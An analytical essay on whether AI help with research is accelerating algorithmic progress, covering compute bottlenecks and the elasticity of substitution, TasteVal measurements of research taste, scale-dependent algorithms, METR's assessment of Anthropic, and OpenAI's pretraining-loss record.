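Better training methods come mostly from experiments. A researcher has an idea for a new architecture or a new mix of data, trains some models with it and some without, and compares the results. Those runs need chips. If a company suddenly has a hundred times as many AI researchers but the same chips, each researcher gets a hundredth of the compute. If the number of experiments limits progress, AI can multiply research labour many times over and barely speed up algorithmic progress.

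Companies have little spare compute to move to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs, so cancelling every final run would have increased experimental compute by just a ninth. AI systems that do research also run on chips, which leaves less compute for the experiments they design.

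### How σ sets a ceiling

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily research labour can replace experimental compute. A standard formula from economics combines labour L and experimental compute K into a single quantity, research effort R. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

R = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Both inputs start at 1, so R does too. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows. Only the compute term is left, and with K still at 1, research effort can never exceed

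ceiling = 2^(σ / (1 − σ))

This gives a ceiling of 2 for σ = 0.5 and 32 for σ = 0.83. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

The table applies the formula to the four-year example. It assumes that research labour rises steadily to 100 times its starting level by the top of the range, that λ is 1, and that physical compute keeps growing at its old rate. It also assumes, as before, that ordinary growth in staff and compute is just enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding improvements.

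| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times | 3.0 years |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 3.7 times | 5 times | 2.5 years |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 6.0 times | 32 times | 2.3 years |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No ceiling | 2.1 years |

If σ is 0.5, algorithmic growth can at most double, from 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude a year. Total growth then stays below 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, and the crossing takes at least 2.7 years, however many AI researchers the company has.

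The crossing times differ much less than the ceilings. AI spends most of the crossing in the lower part of the range, where research labour has risen only a few-fold and even a σ of 0.5 allows some gain. Duplicated work narrows the differences further. With λ at 0.5, the crossing takes 3.5 years if σ is 0.5 and 2.9 years if σ is 1. So a low σ makes the speed-up small but does not cancel it.

The equal weights were chosen for convenience and may give labour too much weight. In this formula, the weight on compute should roughly match compute's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. Giving compute the other two thirds lowers the ceiling from 2 to 1.5 for σ = 0.5, and from 32 to about 8 for σ = 0.83.

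### An attempt to measure σ

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate σ using data up to 2024 from four AI companies: DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Their method relies on compute having become much cheaper relative to salaries. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and a company trying to keep its costs down responds by using 2% more research compute per employee, its σ is 2. A company that cannot replace people with chips would hardly change its compute per employee.

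They also work out what σ implies once AI can do everything a human researcher does. With compute fixed, progress keeps accelerating under these conditions:

- If σ is above 1, the returns to research, r, must exceed 1, just as they would without any bottleneck.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by the weight on labour must exceed 1. With equal weights, r has to be above 2.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier to find.

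Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible, because it would let a fixed number of human researchers produce accelerating progress. This test concerns the long run, where a σ of 0.95 rules out self-sustaining acceleration just as firmly as a σ of 0.5. But a σ of 0.95 still puts the ceiling at more than 500,000 times the current research effort, far above what crossing the human range requires.

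The estimate depends on how the second input is defined. When Whitfill and Wu use raw research compute, σ is 2.58, so labour and compute replace each other easily. When they use the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. The two results differ because a single operation became much cheaper, but the largest runs grew even faster, so the price of an experiment of that size rose, and it rose faster than wages. Companies shifted spending towards compute throughout, which looks like substitution if the input is raw compute, since its price fell, but like dependence if the input is experiments, since their price rose.

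Neither result deserves much weight. The data on research compute are the weakest part. According to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu apply that ratio to every company in every year. An error in the ratio would do no harm if the true ratio were constant, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be off. The problem is worse for the second version, because a constant ratio means that the number of large experiments never varies in the data. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, many of the wages come from job postings, and the mix of chips at each company is partly guesswork. A company that expects a breakthrough may also hire people and buy chips at the same time, regardless of price. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive in a 2026 paper.

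### Davidson's replies

There is no good estimate of σ for AI research, so sceptics have used one from another field. Epoch AI pointed to a σ of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which implies a ceiling of about 5. Davidson responds in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note. He has heard that estimates for the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which imply ceilings between roughly 2 and 100, and he gives several reasons for not applying them to AI research.

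The studies behind the estimate of σ = 0.7 often observe a roughly twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas automated research could change it by several orders of magnitude. They also count additional workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Most cover only short periods, and over decades σ appears to be close to 1, perhaps because companies invent production methods that suit whatever has become abundant. These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 0.7, but they do not show that the right figure is higher. The long-run argument is weakest during the crossing, because the fast-thinking AI systems that Davidson suggests could reorganise research in days or weeks would already be near the top of the human range or beyond it.

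Davidson also considers any ceiling below 10 implausible in itself. A ceiling of 2, for example, would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers using today's chips could only double the pace, even though they could presumably think of better ideas, abandon failing experiments early and optimise every step. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that the pace would rise sixfold if every researcher at a company were as good as its best, which would already exceed a ceiling of 5. But eight people's guesses are weak evidence, and they rest on the same intuition as Davidson's argument. He accepts that a sceptic could simply insist that the ceiling is low. The pace at Anthropic in 2026 is stronger evidence, because a doubling of total progress is hard to reconcile with a ceiling of 2 on the algorithmic half.

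Another reply is that research depends on the number of experiments rather than the amount of compute, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given capability. Both inputs in the formula then grow together, and the ceiling rises with them. One objection is that results from small models may not carry over to larger ones, so only experiments near the size of the largest runs count, and better algorithms do not increase their number. Davidson answers that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer such experiments, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. Frontier training runs have recently grown fivefold a year and the world's AI computing capacity about 3.3-fold, so the number of frontier-sized runs that capacity could support has fallen by about a third each year. However,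 companies have hired rapidly over the same period, which may have partly offset the effect of having fewer large experiments.

Davidson's highest-ranked argument is that AI can improve by several routes, and it is enough for one of them to avoid the bottleneck. If large experiments stall, developers might still improve the software tools around a model, or use data from each system to train the next. But two of the routes he lists, running smaller experiments and designing experiments better, still need some compute. Gains from software tools would also soon run out if nothing else improved, as Ord argues about the shortest feedback loops.

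Davidson concludes that σ for AI research most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, and argues that the exact value within this range makes little difference until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold seems too high, since the formula shows a thousandfold increase in labour raising research effort about 10-fold if σ is 0.83 and 32-fold if σ is 1. For a hundredfold increase in labour, the most that the example needs, the corresponding figures are 6-fold and 10-fold.

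He estimates a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute by five orders of magnitude in under a year, despite the bottleneck. Crossing the human range is much easier because, in the example, it takes four orders of magnitude, doesn't have to happen within a year, and new chips provide part of the increase.

### Choosing better experiments

Researchers can also get more from scarce compute by choosing experiments well. Jaffe and Sherburn measured this skill with TasteVal by comparing how much experimental compute AI systems and human experts need to reach the same score. Each attempt gets one H100, a standard Nvidia AI chip, for 40 hours of computing within five days.

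The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.4. In the formula for research effort, this has the same effect as 2.3 times the experimental compute and raises any ceiling by the same factor. A ceiling of 2 would become 4.6, and the shortest possible crossing in the example would fall from 2.7 to 1.4 years.

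The experts are a reasonable standard, but not an extreme one. They had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and each first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading relevant literature. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. But with 24 experts and eight tasks, the best attempt at each task comes from the best of about three people, not from the best researcher in the world.

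In a further test that bears directly on σ, Jaffe and Sherburn varied how much Claude Opus 5.0 thought between experiments. The more it thought, the less experimental compute it needed. In the most extreme setting, it had to keep reasoning until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (fragments of words) or the current experiment had finished. It began to write down numerical predictions before running experiments and to list conditions for stopping them. It was 1.38 times as efficient as at its usual maximum effort, at a total cost 53% higher. This is labour replacing compute, though the 95% interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, which includes no gain.

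Thinking cannot replace the experiments altogether. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked AI systems to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best system closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess, which repeats the last score, and the error that random variation makes unavoidable. At the current rate of improvement, systems would close 90% of the gap in late 2030.

The tasks favour AI because they are small and the systems can score their work quickly and with little noise, whereas frontier research involves far larger runs and often has no clean measure of success. To see how much the scoring mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, so the systems had to devise their own tests. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54, and an older model lost a similar proportion. Four tasks are too few for a statistically significant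 result, and the comparison is unfair to AI because the experts could see the scoring method. But halving Opus 5.5's efficiency would remove most of its lead.

The result also measures time saved on one chip, not whether the same work can be done with fewer chips. Running experiments one after another lets a researcher learn from each before designing the next, while a large cluster mostly allows more experiments at once. On the other hand, an average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the chip, against $9,123 for an expert, so a developer could spend much more on each attempt and probably get better results.

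Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best systems has doubled every three months, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. So AI systems are rapidly learning to match expert results with less compute, but are much slower to surpass them. Jaffe and Sherburn found no genuinely new component in any of the AI systems' 540 final submissions. They found none in the human submissions either, most of which combined known techniques, so the lack of invention may be due to the tasks as much as the systems.

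TasteVal also leaves out the choice of what to work on, and a company could use its chips very efficiently on the wrong problems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes an Anthropic benchmark made up of pairs of research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and another human researcher would reach an estimated 77%.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

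Some of the most valuable improvements are hard to find with small experiments, however well researchers choose them. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that gain by removing improvements from a small modern model and measuring how much extra compute it then needed. At small scale, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain, even after adding other researchers' estimates for techniques they had not tested.

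Most of the rest seems to come from two changes whose advantage grows with the size of the training run: the switch from LSTMs, an older type of language model, to transformers, and a better division of compute between larger models and more training data. By extrapolation, at the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 10^22 operations, the switch to transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352 and the better division cuts it by another factor of 3.7. All the other changes together contribute a factor of 2.6. The total is about 3,400, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

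The extrapolation is long, since the transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The result is also sensitive to how well LSTMs would have scaled with more careful tuning, and the study doesn't cover anything after 2023, such as the training of reasoning models. But Epoch AI also thinks that much of the measured gain may come from scaling up a handful of changes, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that Gundlach and colleagues may understate the effect. They count another technique, which activates only part of a model at a time, as a fixed twofold gain, while later studies put it at 7-fold or 20-fold in large runs and still growing.

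This evidence weakens Davidson's reply about small experiments. An idea that looks modest in a small test may prove as important as the transformer, and researchers cannot be sure without a large run. Gundlach and colleagues note that some algorithms could even perform worse at small scale and better at large scale. The evidence also weakens Davidson's historical argument that progress continued while frontier-sized experiments became scarcer, because part of that measured progress may have come from using old ideas in ever larger training runs, not from new discoveries.

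The measured rate of algorithmic progress can depend on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger modern models that all use the same algorithm. Algorithmic efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but it does not grow when measured against an ordinary transformer.

Using figures from an earlier version of the study, Forethought calculates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months on the historical path, but would have doubled only every 13 months in training runs of a fixed, small size. So roughly half of the measured growth depended on larger runs. In the four-year example, AI help can therefore speed up only 0.25 of the 0.5 orders of magnitude a year that algorithms contribute. If that part rises tenfold by the top of the range, the crossing takes 2.6 years instead of 2.1. If its speed-up is capped at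 twofold, the crossing takes at least 3.2 years. A fast crossing would also leave less time for physical compute to grow, which would limit the gains from scale-dependent improvements.

That calculation may be too pessimistic, because AI researchers could discover new scale-dependent algorithms as well as small tweaks. Forethought argues that each increase in compute may make available new improvements that were useless or invisible before. If so, past progress at a fixed scale is weaker evidence of how much remains to be found, and acceleration with fixed compute could be more or less likely, depending on what the new improvements are. Larger runs would also make such improvements easier to recognise. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM, so finding the transformer would take less research taste than it did in 2017.

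### How far the loop is from sustaining itself

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026), a futurist and science fiction author, doubts that the feedback will ever become self-sustaining. Naam argues that progress gets harder, so keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and developers may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. On this view, AI help makes up for the loss of easy discoveries, so the growth rate need not rise. Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

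That gap is much wider than the one in the model by Cunningham and colleagues, which Naam's essay refers to. They estimate an effect of 9% per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against a threshold of 15%, so the effect would have to be only 1.7 times as large. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, remains agnostic because the case rests on many assumptions. Naam also accepts that the case could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He still expects AI to progress faster than almost any other technology, so he argues more against a runaway process than against a crossing somewhat shorter than the constant-growth estimate.

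Cunningham and colleagues left research taste out of their estimate, and Jaffe and Sherburn add it. On TasteVal, the efficiency of the best systems now doubles with every 4.6 points on the index, which adds about 15% to effective experimental compute per point. If the same held in frontier laboratories and AI did all the research, the loop would sustain itself for most of the values Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. In the AI Futures Project's model, with Kokotajlo's inputs from August 2026, using the TasteVal estimate raises the share of simulations in which better taste alone keeps progress accelerating from 51% to 88%. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations because they depend on the recent trend continuing and on the unmeasured parts of taste improving just as fast.

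The first result also changes sharply if people still do part of the work. When a third of research spending goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself only for the upper half of the plausible values, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. If salaries take a third of research budgets and experiments use 90% of the compute, experiments take about 60% of spending, which is above that limit. So for most of the crossing, the acceleration has to come from AI taking over more of the research and from a growing supply of chips.

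## What was measured inside AI companies in 2026

AI systems already do part of the research at the leading companies. If this raises the growth rate, the companies' own records should show some of the rise, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders see more of those records than AI developers usually do. The records are fairly good evidence of whether progress has sped up, but weaker evidence that AI caused the change. They are weaker still as evidence of whether the rate keeps rising as AI gets better at research, and the crossing time depends on this.

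### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied about two and a half full-time METR employees. METR held about 15 interviews at the company and reviewed internal data on benchmark results, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

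METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

That ratio depends on how the data are analysed. METR gets between 1.1 and 2.9 with other reasonable methods, and 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

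Taking all the evidence into account, METR judges that the pace on well-specified tasks has doubled, but it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. In the four-year example, multiplying g0 by those factors gives constant-growth estimates of 3.1 and 1.3 years, before any further acceleration. METR's judgement also leaves out much of research taste, because it covers only well-specified tasks.

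Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled the matter.

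Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company wrote in its August Risk Report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating, meaning that they no longer registered improvements. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup factor was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

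In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The two figures near 2 measure different things, so they confirm each other less directly than they seem to. Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI. METR compared recent progress with an earlier period when AI already helped somewhat, and it counted acceleration from every cause. Suppose AI had made total progress 1.2 times as fast in the earlier period and accounts for 80% of the later acceleration, as METR guesses. AI would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier one, and to 2.1 times what it would be without AI.

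### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR examined Anthropic's compute data and, as Lorica reports, is confident that faster growth in training compute, which would be the simplest alternative explanation, does not account for the acceleration. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member, posting as Tenobrus, who attributes a very large part of the acceleration in AI research to gains in compute efficiency rather than to more compute. Better training methods are the obvious remaining candidate, but people can invent those too, so ruling out training compute does not by itself point to AI as the cause.

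METR calls its guess of about 80% for AI's share of the current acceleration substantially uncertain. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50%. The disagreement concerns compute for experiments, not for final training runs. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for testing ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

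software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling software progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if research compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. An estimate that leaves out the extra compute therefore overstates AI's contribution.

The table shows what AI's contribution would be at each share, calculated by multiplying the increase in pace since the earlier period by AI's share of that increase.

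| Pace of total progress, relative to the earlier period | Pace from AI's contribution alone, if its share is 80% | If its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times (lowest alternative analysis) | 1.08 times | 1.05 times |
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 1.32 times | 1.20 times |
| 1.9 times (main estimate) | 1.72 times | 1.45 times |
| 2.9 times (highest alternative analysis) | 2.52 times | 1.95 times |

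Tadepalli's correction matters more for the future than for the past. When a company buys more research compute because its AI has improved, its research speeds up, and g includes that gain whatever its cause. But the company can only repeat the purchase as fast as it can obtain chips, whereas better AI labour adds to research without waiting for more chips to be made.

A more serious challenge concerns reinforcement learning, which developers have relied on heavily since 2024 to train reasoning models. In this method, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short comments, that Anthropic may simply have seen the effect of this method later than OpenAI did.

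The argument rests on the timing of the accelerations. In mid-to-late 2024, the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast. Nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI, whose models then held the lead for a while. Anthropic's models did not speed up at that point. Their rate of improvement doubled suddenly in late 2025, and was roughly constant before and after that change. If coding agents had sped up everyone's research in 2025, the industry should have accelerated a second time, to about four times its original pace. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once.

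This would also help explain why METR gets only 1.4 with all developers included. OpenAI's faster trend was already under way for most of the comparison period, from March 2024 to October 2025, so the combined trend had less room to accelerate afterwards.

Some indirect support comes from Epoch AI, which looked for an acceleration around 2024 on four measures and found one on three of them. The exception was an index built from WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. One explanation Epoch AI suggests is that recent reinforcement learning did not focus on such conditions. If so, a change in training can raise most capability scores quickly without making research any faster.

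METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. The disagreement is about 2026. Anthropic's pace should now hold steady if a training method doubled it once and AI help added nothing, but it should keep rising if AI has become the main cause, as METR believes. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that is a judgement about what could happen, not a measurement.

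The shape of the acceleration is also disputed. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in November with different trend lines. Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of larger models, in 2026, and a larger model can cause a one-time jump in scores without changing the speed of research. METR had rejected the idea that the data show only such a jump, but dprkay judged that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well. Two of the unnamed models in METR's graph also share dates with public models and score within two points of them, a difference of less than about three weeks of progress. Each may be a version of the same pretrained model as its public counterpart, in which case the graph contains fewer independent observations than it appears to.

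If there is a jump, the forecaster should shorten W once, because AI has already covered some of the distance. If the slope is steeper, the forecaster should use a higher g0. The forecaster should replace the constant-growth estimate with the integral only if the slope steepens further as AI improves.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems. It measures how badly a model, before any reinforcement learning, predicts text it did not see in training. Researchers also report it as log-perplexity, which is lower when the model gave more probability to the words that came next. A developer cannot improve this score by training the model to take exams, and good models do not soon reach the best possible score.

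In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. It covers 13 models, all tested on the same held-out data from OpenAI's own code. Pachocki wanted developers to adopt shared limits based on loss and other measures, and to cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

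Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to models' loss by release date. The first line falls by 0.022 a year. The second, which starts in February 2026, falls by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss improves as much in six months as it did in the previous three and a half years. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model.

Under the usual scaling laws, each order of magnitude of effective compute reduces loss by less than the one before, so loss would fall more and more slowly if effective compute grew at a constant rate. If those laws hold for this data, a sevenfold faster fall in loss means that the effective compute in OpenAI's pretraining has grown at least seven times as fast since February as before.

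That sounds far more dramatic than the doubling at Anthropic in large part because OpenAI started from a very slow pace. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining at OpenAI barely improved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, except in GPT-4.5, a larger model. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from the later stages of training and from reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was very large.

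The LessWrong commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains the whole pattern without assuming that AI helped with the research. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding better methods, then fixed its problems and applied all those methods at once. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. In gw's account, OpenAI could then also use the computing power that had been growing in the meantime for one or more larger runs. By gw's estimate, five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, enough for a large training run of three or four months.

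Spreading the whole fall in loss evenly from late 2022 to autumn 2026 gives somewhat more than 0.04 a year, with no acceleration. That is about twice the slope before 2026, rather than seven times. The data therefore fit a steady underlying rate with a long delay as well as they fit a sudden increase. If the delay hypothesis is right, the fall in loss should slow down once OpenAI has used up the stored research and computing power.

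There are doubts about the measurement too. OpenAI concedes that its held-out data set is small, and Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that, but notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into fragments, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Such a change can affect the loss without making the model better or worse. The release dates also add some noise. If OpenAI began releasing models sooner after training them, loss would appear to fall faster even if the pace of research stayed the same.

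Loss falls with larger training runs as well as with better methods. So even a real sevenfold increase would not show how much came from algorithmic efficiency, where AI help would appear first. To separate the two, OpenAI would have to publish each model's training compute.

### When loss and capability scores disagree

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows it beside OpenAI's, and loss falls over time at both companies. The levels are not comparable because companies use different tokenizers and test data. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For example, it does not account for reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn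 to write code and solve science problems.

Two OpenAI models show how much this omission can matter. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A forecaster who watched only loss would have missed both this gain and the acceleration in capability scores in 2024.

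In 2026 the discrepancy reversed. OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its earlier trend, while capability indexes did not. On 5 December, METR proposed an explanation in a note reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggests that models differ in how well they use the extra tokens they write while working on a problem. Loss measures one prediction at a time, but on a benchmark a model may write thousands of words before it answers. A model that uses those words well can therefore match one that predicts text better but gains less from long reasoning.

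If the hypothesis is right, neither measure alone is a good stand-in for effective compute. Capability could have risen at a steady pace across 2025 and 2026 while its source changed from longer reasoning to better pretraining. The lack of a new break in the indexes also weakens the case that the loss record proves AI now speeds up research. AI help that makes total progress much faster should eventually raise capability scores too, although the latest pretrained models may not yet have had enough reinforcement learning for the effect to appear.

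### What the companies report about their own work

The companies also publish figures on how their researchers use AI. These concern research labour, which is only indirectly related to the growth rate of effective compute, but they can show whether AI is doing more of the work as it improves.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day as in earlier years. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Claude now writes over 80% of the code that the company merges into its products and tools, according to Tom's Hardware. On the hardest and least-specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece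 of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026.

In that last result, skill at AI research clearly rises with each model, but only on one narrow task. Faster code speeds up a training run very little if that code already accounted for a small part of the running time, and a company can't get a fiftyfold speedup on the same piece of work twice.

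METR's researchers disagree about how much eight times the code increases a researcher's total output. Kwa (2026) assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, applies several standard economic models, and finds that coding agents alone have more than doubled total output. Some colleagues at METR reject the assumptions or the conclusion. To see why the result is plausible, suppose that research output rises with the square root of the amount of code, all else being equal. Eight times the code then gives 2.8 times the output.

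Even that would not explain the acceleration that METR measured. In the four-year example, if algorithmic progress rises with the square root of research labour, a 1.9-fold increase in total growth requires about eight times the labour. Anthropic's eightfold increase was in code, which is not the same as an eightfold increase in research labour. Either algorithmic progress responds more strongly to labour than in that example, or other causes contributed, such as more research compute or a new training method.

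Staff surveys are another source, but a poor one. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 used an employee survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its coarse questions and Anthropic's framing. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also criticized the overall argument for overlooking the possibility that AI speeds up research substantially before it can automate all of it. This criticism is more relevant to crossing times, because AI is at that stage for most of a crossing.

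In its own survey on AI use, METR (2026) asked separately how much faster people worked and how much more value they produced. The two can differ widely, since people may spend the time they save on less important tasks. METR regards surveys as a flawed complement to other evidence, mainly because respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

OpenAI's reports measure the work more directly. In September 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI also warned that the overall pace of progress would probably rise less than its measures of coding and experiments,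 because research has many possible bottlenecks.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), tracks what goes into the research, how researchers spend their time, and what comes out, including experiments and capability scores. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives some of the follow-up's estimates of how often agents finish a task without human help.

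| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones in seven months. It also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed three times out of four at writing the code that runs finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

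These are the best published figures on AI taking over more research as its skill rises, but inferring a faster pace from them requires strong assumptions. If agents' share of all research work had equalled their success rate on the shorter tasks, research labour would have risen by about 43% between March and October, and total growth would have risen by about 10% on the same assumptions as above. The true share could be smaller, because researchers tend to pick tasks that suit agents, or larger, because an agent that needs some help may still save most of the time.

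In October 2026, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. If AI saved all the human time on the other 12% and none on the rest, research labour would rise by 14% and total growth by about 3%, far too little to notice.

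Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, in an interview that The News International covered at the end of November. The remark may reflect rapid change since the report, or may be about how quickly the company releases models rather than how capable they are. The index deserves more weight than the remark until the company publishes newer data.

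### How long a rising rate can look like a single jump

The 2026 measurements do not show whether the growth rate rose once or will keep rising, partly because a strong feedback loop and a one-time doubling can produce the same figures for two years. The table gives yearly progress in the four-year example, in orders of magnitude of effective compute. In the strong case, algorithmic growth rises tenfold by the top of the range. The weak case uses METR's automation formula, with the square root of labour.

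| | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One-time doubling after a year | 1.0 | 2.0 | Top reached halfway through |
| Weak feedback | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Strong feedback | 1.2 | 2.4 | Top reached in the first month |

The ratio of second-year to first-year progress would be 2 under both the one-time doubling and the strong feedback, so METR's main estimate for Anthropic, 1.9, fits either. Weak feedback would raise yearly progress by only about 15%, which fits the main estimate less well but is close to METR's lowest alternative figure, 1.1.

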